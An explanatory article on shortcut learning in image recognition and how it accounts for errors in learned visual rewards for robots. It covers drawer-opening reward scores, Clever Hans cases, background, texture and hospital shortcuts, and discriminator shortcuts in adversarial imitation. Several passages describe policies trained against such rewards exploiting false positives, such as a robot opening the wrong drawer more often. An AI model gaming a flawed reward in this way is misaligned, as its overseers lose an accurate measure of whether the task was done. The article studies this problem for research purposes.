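# Shortcut learning in computer vision as an explanation of errors in learned visual rewards

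## What a learned visual reward is, and what a shortcut is

A learned visual reward, also called a reward model, is a trained model that turns camera images, often together with a written instruction, into a score for how well a robot or other agent is doing a task. Engineers use the score to judge or train the agent. The score can be badly wrong when a failed attempt looks right. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated robot 512 times on the instruction to open the middle one of several drawers, and scored every attempt with Robometer, a general-purpose reward model. In about one attempt in seven, the robot failed the task by opening the upper drawer. Those attempts got a mean score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successful attempts and 0.32 for all attempts. Robometer's score depends heavily on whether the robot opened a drawer, and hardly at all on which one. Luo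 and colleagues call this a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot does the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

Image recognition networks make errors that look much like this one. For example, a network labels photographs of cows correctly because of the grass under them, then fails on a cow at the beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". According to *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026), computer vision researchers have studied shortcut learning extensively, while roboticists have only recently begun. Whether the drawer error is also a case of shortcut learning depends on what exactly a shortcut is and on what the reward model had to learn from.

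### Policies, rewards and cameras

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an agent's actions. For a robot arm it takes in the current camera image and puts out the next movement. A reward is a number that grades what came of those movements, and reinforcement learning changes the policy, attempt by attempt, so that it collects more reward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the standard form of the quantity that training maximizes:

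V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that can happen when the policy acts. The formula has no term for the drawer, so r has to express everything the engineers want from the robot.

The task state, meaning the physical facts that decide whether the robot has done the task, should determine r. In the drawer experiment, the robot succeeds if it opens the middle drawer at least 54 mm. A simulator stores that length, but in a real kitchen somebody has to measure it. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, list earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track a liquid, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to detect the state of a door. Each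 new task needs new instruments. Alternatively, a person can label every attempt, or an engineer can tune a formula by trial and error. Lee and colleagues attribute the limited spread of reinforcement learning in real-world robotics to the labour that both of these methods require.

But there is usually a camera already, and people can mostly tell from its images whether a drawer is open. So researchers train a network to make this judgment. This became more useful as policies began to attempt many tasks, because each added task would otherwise need its own hand-made reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for building such evaluators using a large pretrained model.

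### Four kinds of learned visual reward

A success classifier estimates the probability that an image shows the finished task. Singh and colleagues trained one on pictures of the desired outcome, such as a book on its shelf, with images from the robot's own practice as counterexamples. The reward was the logarithm of the estimated probability.

A progress reward estimates how far the task has advanced at each moment, so the policy gets feedback long before the end. The labels often come from elapsed time. For the model in the drawer example, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, labelled frame t of a T-frame expert demonstration as t/T complete. They also trained the model to estimate success, and the drawer scores come from that output. Labels based on elapsed time assume that later frames are closer to completion, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward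 Modeling for Robotic Learning*.

In adversarial imitation, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. Its reward comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the expert's observations from the agent's. The agent is rewarded when the discriminator classifies the agent's observations as the expert's. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, made this work on raw video, without a record of the expert's actions.

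The remaining kind of reward can work without any reward training. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pairs of images and captions, turns both images and sentences into vectors. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the reward. With sentences like "a humanoid robot kneeling", a simulated humanoid learned five of eight tasks. A goal image can replace the sentence. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) measures the distance to the goal image in a representation trained on videos of people. This distance stands for the time still needed to reach the goal, so the reward is also a progress reward.

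None of these models learns from a measurement like the 54 mm. The success classifier comes closest, since a person has confirmed that its goal images show success. A progress reward learns from frame numbers, a discriminator from labels for which of two parties made each recording, and CLIP from captions. Each of these signals correlates with the task state to some degree in the training data, but the correlation may not hold elsewhere.

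### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on new images of the same sort, but fails when the images change in ways that should not matter. A decision rule is any way of assigning labels to images. Only some rules give the right labels on the training images, and only some of those also pass a test on similar new images. Among the rules that pass, the intended rule is the one that still works when the images change.

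"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small network, with three fully connected layers, trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters break the link between shape and position, it drops to random guessing, because it had learned where stars and moons appear but nothing usable about what they look like.

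Several rules were available to it, and they fare differently depending on the test:

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Positions mixed | Sizes mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorize each training picture | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels (moons are smaller) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
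| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Position is a cue here, meaning a feature of the input that a model can use to predict the label. Its link with the label is a spurious correlation, because it holds throughout the training pictures but being at the top right does not make something a star. A star at the top left is a cue conflict, since its position indicates "moon" and its shape indicates "star". Only pictures with such a conflict can show whether the network follows the position rule or the shape rule.

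If two rules give different answers on a share d of the test pictures, their accuracies on that test differ by at most d. When stars and moons appear in their usual places, position and shape always give the same answer, so d is zero, and a million more pictures from the same source would leave it at zero. The same bound applies to rewards. If one test video in a hundred shows the robot acting on the wrong object, a success classifier that ignores which object the robot handled loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. Failures of this kind may be similarly rare in real test sets. Liang and colleagues, who wrote the survey, built their benchmark from recorded robot executions and found that wrong destinations and motions without effect rarely turned up on their own, so they had to collect such cases on purpose.

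The training distribution is the source of the training examples. For a reward model, it includes the scenes, camera angles, robots, and mix of good and bad attempts. A distribution shift is any difference between that source and the source of later inputs. Reward models encounter shifts all the time because a robot that is still learning fails in ways no demonstrator did. Liang and colleagues make this point about the intended use of their reward model, Robometer.

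A shortcut becomes visible only after a shift, but a shift can also cause bad scores for other reasons. Rocamonde and colleagues tried CLIP as a reward for the mountain car, a standard task in which a small car must get up a hill. Training failed with the usual schematic drawing of the hill. When they added realistic textures to the car and the mountain, and a second sentence describing the neutral scene to help isolate the goal, the car reached the goal every time under most settings. They conjecture that the schematic drawing is too different from the photographs CLIP learned from. If so, training failed because CLIP had trouble interpreting the images, rather than because it relied on a misleading cue.

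### The explanation in three premises

Applied to learned visual rewards, the shortcut explanation makes three claims:

1. The training data leave several rules open. The task state predicts the labels, and so does at least one cue.
2. Training favours the cue that is easier to learn.
3. When the cue and the task state part, the score follows the cue.

There is good support for the first premise. Lee and colleagues describe the large robot datasets as dominated by successful demonstrations, in which nearly everything advances together. For example, the arm moves and time passes as the drawer opens. The survey by Liang and colleagues describes a robot that wipes a table and stops while the stain is still there. A reward based on the motion of the rag would have fitted every successful wiping video just as well as one based on the stain.

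Developers can exclude some of these rules through their choice of training data. For Robometer, they paired videos with instructions from other tasks and set the progress label to zero, which rules out a reward that ignores the instruction altogether. But two tasks drawn at random usually differ in much more than which drawer they mention. A rule that checks only for drawer-opening would get most of those pairs right without distinguishing the middle drawer from the others.

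The stars and moons example also illustrates the second premise. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the image. Whether position is the easy cue therefore depends on the architecture as well as the pictures. They list four factors that together determine what is easy: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimization method. The usual loss for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor that works.

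A model can rely on a shortcut feature that is easy to learn even when another feature predicts the right action more reliably. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes this problem for robot policies, drawing on earlier work by Hermann and colleagues, with u for the feature that should decide the action and v for the shortcut feature. The ideal policy satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), so once u is known, v makes no difference to the action a. The counterpart for a reward would be r(u, v) = r(u). Two videos that end with the same drawers open by the same amounts should get the same score, whatever else differs between them.

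This is also the premise that is hardest to check from scores alone. It assumes that the network could have learned the intended feature but learned something easier instead. The network may not have been able to learn it. Luo and colleagues observe that their tasks depend on distinctions that vision-language models are known to handle poorly, such as which of several objects a spatial word picks out. A model that cannot connect "middle" with the right drawer would produce the same scores of 0.61 and 0.64, but it would be odd to call this a shortcut when the model never had the ability to make the connection.

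The third premise rests on observation. The drawer scores support it, and so does the survey's test of 27 evaluators on videos of real robots. When elapsed time and task state diverge in those videos, most of the evaluators' scores track elapsed time. Results like these establish the pattern but not its cause, because a score can track a cue for reasons other than those in the first two premises.

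### What a policy does with the error

Even if all three premises hold, they explain only where a wrong score comes from. If an image classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them, its number of mistakes depends on how many photographs of cows on beaches it receives, which it doesn't influence. A policy in training, by contrast, produces the images that the reward model scores, and training makes high-scoring images more common, whether or not the scores are correct.

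That makes false positives, meaning high scores for attempts that did not do the task, matter more than they do in image recognition. In 2019, Singh and colleagues reasoned that a policy exploits a classifier through its false positives, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the classifier rates as success. They therefore had their robot ask a person about the images with the highest estimated probability of success. False positives do more damage under higher optimization pressure, which is how strongly the use of a reward favours whatever scores highest. Picking the best videos from a fixed collection applies little pressure, and the worst outcome is a bad pick. Training a policy applies a lot, and Liang and colleagues conclude in their survey that a reward model needs to be more accurate as the pressure grows. In the drawer experiment, training against Robometer made the robot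 open both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often.

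## Texture, background and other shortcuts in image recognition

Image classifiers are a good place to test the three premises because an experimenter can change one thing in a photograph, such as the ground under a cow, and see whether the label changes. That is much harder to do with a robot's attempt at a task. Most of these experiments date from 2018 or later, but what they look for has an older name, the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse.

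### Clever Hans and the horse pictures

In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect means that a model reaches a right answer through an unintended cue. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, Hans scraped his hoof to count out the answer and could tell from his trainer when to stop. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that he followed the subtle facial expressions of whoever asked the question, and failed when he could not see them. Geirhos and colleagues, in their article on shortcut learning, describe laboratory rats that appeared to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

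Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a small source tag in a corner. The classifier they studied used Fisher vectors, a technique that predates current neural networks, and had excellent test scores. It recognized some horse pictures by the horse and rider, some by the wooden hurdles of a riding course, and some by the tag. When the experimenters cut out the tag, the evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse".

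They also trained a neural network on the same photographs, and it did not use the tag. So the same data can produce a shortcut in one model and not in another. But the network had its own Clever Hans strategy. It needed square inputs, so the engineers padded the edges of each picture, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this border to recognize aeroplanes, and its output changed a lot when the experimenters padded the pictures differently. The cue came from the preprocessing, so nobody would have found it by looking through the original photographs.

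### Backgrounds

The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image-tagging service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included terms for water and the seashore but none for an animal.

Beery and colleagues' main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. All the pictures from one trap have nearly the same background. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 traps in the American Southwest, trained a network on ten of the locations, and tested it on new pictures from those ten and from nine others. The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones, although the mix of species was similar overall.

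This experiment doesn't establish that networks classify by background, though later papers cite it as evidence that they do. Beery and colleagues repeated it with pictures cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background. The error was then 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but it grew relative to the error at familiar locations. Some of the errors at new locations probably come from differences in lighting, camera and angle. The images are still used to test transfer to new places. For instance, *WildIng* (2026) combines them with camera-trap images from the African savanna.

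Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of pictures and pasted over the gaps to isolate the background. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. This confirms the first premise, that the cue predicts the label, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network uses the cue.

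Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto the background of another picture, either from the same class or from a random one. Both versions have the same pasting artefacts, so any difference in accuracy comes from what the background indicates about the class. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on all of ImageNet was 82.3% accurate with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% accurate with random ones. The gap was 6 to 14 points across the networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. The researchers could not explain why full ImageNet training reduced the gap. They tested whether finer classes or more pictures were responsible and found no evidence for either.

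More accurate networks were generally less sensitive to misleading backgrounds, even though they were also better at classifying images from the background alone. A random background lowered accuracy by a few points, but by searching, Xiao and colleagues could find a background for 87.5% of the objects that made the network give the background's class instead of the object's. This difference matters for rewards because training a policy is also a search for high-scoring images.

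Removing the background to leave an object on plain black also produces an unnatural picture, so *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three neutral backgrounds as controls: black, white, and noise dominated by coarse patterns.

### A hospital as a cue

The clearest demonstration that a spurious correlation causes a shortcut is a study of chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and used X-rays from Indiana as an outside test. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

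They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals got 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Ranking patients only by their hospital gave 0.861 on the combined test.

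This evidence doesn't prove that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues varied the correlation between the two. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
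| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on and, generally, the worse they did on images from Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the gap in performance nearly disappeared. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut.

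The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray helps to identify the hospital, but it isn't necessary, even though people often retell this story as being about the token. Masking it would have left the shortcut in place, because other parts of the image also reveal the source. A separate network correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, and on average 36 of 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

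Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that testing at other hospitals might miss. A network could learn to detect a collapsed lung by looking for the chest tube used to treat it. The tube would be a good predictor at any hospital that treats the condition, but useless for diagnosing a new patient who has no tube yet.

### Texture against shape

Texture is part of the object the network should recognize, unlike backgrounds and hospital tokens, so it is harder to say whether relying on texture is a mistake. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognize objects by their texture or by their shape.

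Silhouettes and line drawings seem like the obvious test, and networks did much worse on them than people. But networks also do badly on any picture that looks unlike a photograph, so this could have been a reaction to the style of the image. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images in 16 categories and showed them to people and to four networks. They then counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and computed

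shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, and the other three networks had between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The low number might mean that a CNN cannot learn shape. To check, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%. The network was therefore able to learn the intended feature but learned something else from ordinary photographs. The second premise requires this, and nobody knows whether it is also true of the drawer scores.

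Texture was also nearly enough for classifying ordinary pictures. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which could not relate distant parts of an object, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of normal ImageNet pictures. The same design scored 10.0% on the repainted pictures.

### Why the easy cue wins

A network sometimes relies on one cue even when another predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this preference with two quantities. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

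They built artificial data in which they could set each quantity separately. Every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: z_c for the core feature and z_s for the shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve with a spread of 1, centred at +μ when the label is +1 and at −μ when it is −1. The best guess from one number alone is its sign, and the predictivity ρ is the probability that this guess is right:

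ρ = P(y = sign(z))

Suppose the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85. Then μ is 1.28 for the core feature and 1.04 for the shortcut. The network never sees the two numbers directly. It sees a list of 100 values,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the α's are volume controls. Let α_s be 64 times α_c. This makes the shortcut more available without making it more informative, since its noise is 64 times larger too.

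In the experiments, the core feature z_c and the shortcut z_s had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The best rule, from standard statistics, is then the sign of 0.66 z_c + 0.27 z_s, which is right about 90.7% of the time. It gives the core feature two and a half times the weight of the shortcut, and is less than one percentage point more accurate than the core feature alone. A classifier that used only the shortcut would be right 85% of the time, which would look reasonably good on a normal test, but it would be wrong whenever the two features conflict and the core feature is right.

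Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best rule's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to 1. With these settings, they found that trained networks had a clear bias toward the shortcut, and that it increased as they added layers. Linear models, which can only compute a weighted sum of their inputs, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

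They also derived a condition for when this happens, using an approximation of a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs). The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c.

So a cue's strength is its availability multiplied by a number that increases with its predictivity. In the example, the network prefers the shortcut when it is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as available as the core feature. The condition shows which cue the network prefers but not how strongly, and the derivation needs several simplifications, so 1.24 should not be treated as a threshold for real networks.

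The usual intuition is that a network relies on the louder cue because it learns that cue first. The quieter cue needs weights 64 times as large to have the same effect, so the network learns it more slowly. Once the network gets most examples right, little error is left to push it toward the quieter cue. This can't be the whole explanation, because it also applies to linear models.

Larger features in a photograph are more available to a model. Hermann and colleagues made images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label, and varied how many pixels each shape covered. When one shape covered four times as many pixels as the other, a ResNet-18 was biased toward the larger shape even when its colour was the worse predictor. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive of the kind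 of bird, accuracy fell on birds with the wrong background, by much more than the statistics justified. Accuracy on those birds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

A cue's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the label outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose with this correlation. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the model learned after another one.

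Something similar may be true of the drawers. A moving arm and an opening drawer fill much of the video, while the middle and upper drawers differ in position and in one word of the instruction, so the opening is the more available cue by pixel count.

### The dispute over texture

Texture bias became the standard example of a shortcut, but it has since been disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three criticisms of the cue-conflict experiment. First, the transferred "texture" also contains colours and bits of contour. Second, it covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape appears in only one place. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. The second criticism is about availability. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment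 in which networks relied more on shape as the background texture faded.

Burgert and colleagues removed cues one at a time instead of setting them against each other. To remove shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse grid removed global shape, and a fine one removed local shape. To remove texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges, and to remove colour, they converted the picture to grey. They measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. Twenty people did the same task, choosing their answers from a list of words.

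| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy without texture and about a quarter without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. They also found that networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and networks for medical images more on colour.

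The comparison between the columns is not quite fair. Burgert and colleagues report measures by which smoothing leaves about half of the texture signal, while the fine shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape signal. They acknowledge that their methods reduce cues but do not eliminate them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges. The disagreement is also partly about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of bottles as a bottle "texture", although each bottle has a local shape.

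More importantly, the two methods measure different things. A network might use texture whenever it recognizes one, and shape otherwise. Smoothing away the texture would hardly hurt it, because it could still use shape, so the removal test would show little reliance on texture. But in the conflict test, it would call every cat with elephant skin an elephant. The conflict test is the relevant one for learned rewards, because when the robot opens the wrong drawer, the cue is still in the video and points to the wrong answer.

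Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that in many existing cue-conflict images, neither people nor networks can make out both cues. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that a substantial fraction were hard to recognize. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs answer with any ImageNet class, the networks on average gave the shape's class for 4% of the images and the texture's class for 21%, so most answers were neither. When they restricted the choice to the test's own classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias computed from these averages is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.

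A ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a network giving 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same bias as one giving 80% and 20%. Their benchmark uses clearer images and measures sensitivity to shape and to texture separately. They also criticize the removal experiments for not fully accounting for low-level texture.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests shape without any competing texture. It uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to look like a wolf in one, for example, and an elephant in the other. Only the arrangement distinguishes the two, and a model scores only if it gets both right. Training on repainted pictures, which had raised shape bias so much, hardly improved this score. The training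 apparently made networks worse at texture more than it made them better at overall shape.

This evidence contradicts the claim that CNNs are texture-biased by nature. The older networks did rely heavily on small-scale structure, whether one calls it texture or local shape, but the extent depended on their training. The pneumonia experiment is a better-supported example of a shortcut because the experimenters controlled the correlation.

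### The networks that reward models build on

Most current reward models build on a vision-language model such as CLIP, or on a self-supervised model, which learns from images without labels. Few start from a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels, which is much worse at recognizing shape. Doshi and colleagues compared 86 models on the anagram test, and the best were vision-language or self-supervised models. A vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other) got 23.61% of the pairs right after ordinary training with labels. A transformer of the same size from SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, got 77.78%, although the two had about the same accuracy on ImageNet. In the removal experiment by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP came closest to people when shape or texture was missing. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026)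 reports that, on new cue-conflict images, standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted markedly toward shape.

So a reward model with a modern backbone may not rely much on texture, but it can rely on other shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined what makes two images similar according to CLIP and two self-supervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. For a pair of garbage truck pictures, CLIP's similarity came partly from a logo printed in the corner, much like the tag on the horse pictures. For pictures of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly to the fish.

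Kauffmann and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on top of these models and broke the correlations. When every truck picture had a logo, the accuracy of the CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while that of a network trained directly on labels fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. When they kept, of the fish pictures, only those with people and rebalanced the classes, the accuracy of the classifier based on Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6%.

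These losses are moderate, but a medical example looks worse. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy. One source contained only negative X-rays, and the classifier got all of them right. In the other, more varied source, it gave false positives for 40% of the patients without COVID-19, though that was only ten of 25 X-rays. The model again relied on a shortcut, treating X-rays as similar because they had similar text printed on them.

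Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to how the models learn than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and printed words and faces are very useful for this. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognize that two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both. These cues help the model during this first stage of training and become shortcuts only when somebody uses it for a task in which the words or the person should not matter. Every classifier built on the same model can inherit them.

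A reward that scores a robot by the distance between its camera image and a goal image, such as a picture of an open drawer, relies on the same kind of similarity. If a printed label or a person's face makes the two images similar, it could raise the reward whether or not the drawer is open.

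## Imitation rewards that recognize the scene instead of the skill

In adversarial imitation, the discriminator that supplies the reward is an image classifier, so findings about shortcuts in image recognition should apply more directly here than to other learned rewards. The expert's recordings usually differ from the agent's in more than skill. For example, the expert's gripper may be newer, or the objects on the table may lie in different places, and the discriminator can use any such difference to tell the two apart.

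### A classifier used as a reward

Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known form of the method in 2016, under the name generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a version that needs only the expert's observations and no record of the expert's actions. The discriminator D takes an observation s and estimates the probability that it came from the expert. Training adjusts D to maximize

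E_expert[log D(s)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s))]

The first average is over the demonstrations, and it is highest when D is 1 for all of them. The second is over the agent's own attempts, and it is highest when D is 0 for all of them. This is the usual training objective for a classifier with two classes. The agent's reward is

R(s) = −log(1 − D(s))

The agent receives a reward of 0.01 if the discriminator gives an observation a 1% chance of coming from the expert, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 99%. Training updates the policy to collect more of this reward, retrains the discriminator on the agent's new attempts, and repeats the cycle.

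The discriminator's labels record only who produced each observation, not whether it shows success. A network that classifies shapes by position will mislabel a star that appears at the top left. But a discriminator that recognizes the expert by the colour of the gripper will correctly label everything the agent produces, so its output is wrong only when it is used as a reward.

### Why the problem grows as the agent improves

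With unlimited data, the best possible discriminator is D(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_A(s)), where p_E(s) and p_A(s) are the frequencies of s in the expert's and the agent's recordings. The reward then becomes log(1 + p_E(s)/p_A(s)). Suppose an image has a part u that shows behaviour, such as whether a block is in the air, and a part v that shows scenery, such as the gripper's colour. If the two vary independently, the ratio splits in two:

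R = log(1 + [p_E(u)/p_A(u)] × [p_E(v)/p_A(v)])

In the first case, the scenery is the same in the expert's and the agent's images, so the second ratio is 1. Half of the expert's images show the block in the air, compared with 1% of the agent's. An image with the block in the air then earns a reward of 3.9 and any other image earns 0.4, so the policy learns to lift. Once the agent lifts as often as the expert, both kinds of image earn 0.69. The equal rewards are harmless, because if the robot starts dropping the block again, the first ratio moves away from 1 and lifting earns more.

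This safeguard fails when the scenery differs between the demonstrations and the agent's images. If the agent's gripper has a colour that never appears in the demonstrations, the second ratio is zero for every image the agent produces. The reward is then log 1, or zero, whatever the agent does.

Real discriminators don't start out at this optimum. According to Żołna and colleagues, a discriminator can use either behaviour or scenery at the start of training, because both separate the expert from the agent. As the agent improves, behaviour separates them less, so the discriminator has to rely more on scenery. The rewards become uninformative and the agent gets worse. Late in training, the shortcut explanation doesn't need its second premise, that training favours the easier cue. A discriminator with no such preference would still end up using the gripper, because nothing else distinguishes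 the two sets of images.

Żołna and colleagues' first countermeasure, actor early stopping, keeps success rare in the agent's data. It restarts each attempt before the robot has spent much time succeeding, so raised blocks appear mainly in the demonstrations and the first ratio stays high. A fixed cut-off worked when tuned, but the best number of steps varied by task. Their default rule restarts an attempt when the discriminator's score has exceeded its median for that attempt for ten steps in a row. Stopping according to the true task reward worked even better, but that reward isn't available in practice.

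### Two irrelevant blocks

Żołna and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task. Each attempt lasts 200 steps and scores one point for each step at which the task is complete, for a maximum return of 200. The imitation agents were trained without these points.

In the basic task, the robot lifts a red block. A second version adds a blue and a green block that are irrelevant to the task. The table below gives the approximate best return in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs. TRAIL is Żołna and colleagues' method, which combines early stopping with a further constraint on the discriminator. For "Distorted images", they added noise to the discriminator's training images and randomly changed the brightness, contrast, colour saturation, cropping and rotation.

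| Method | Distorted images | Lifting | Lifting with two extra blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL with early stopping | yes | 165 | 30 |
| GAIL with early stopping | no | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL | yes | 155 | 180 |
| TRAIL | no | 165 | 10 |

The two methods are about equally good without the extra blocks, but with them the GAIL agent's return falls from 165 to 30. The skill is the same in both versions, and the demonstrators' robot looks exactly like the agent's.

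The GAIL discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. The agent's attempts started from new random layouts, so the discriminator could identify the agent by the unfamiliar layout alone. To check this, Żołna and colleagues collected 25 more demonstrations that they didn't use for training. The GAIL discriminator's output approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified skilled human demonstrations as the agent's work. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar scores to both sets.

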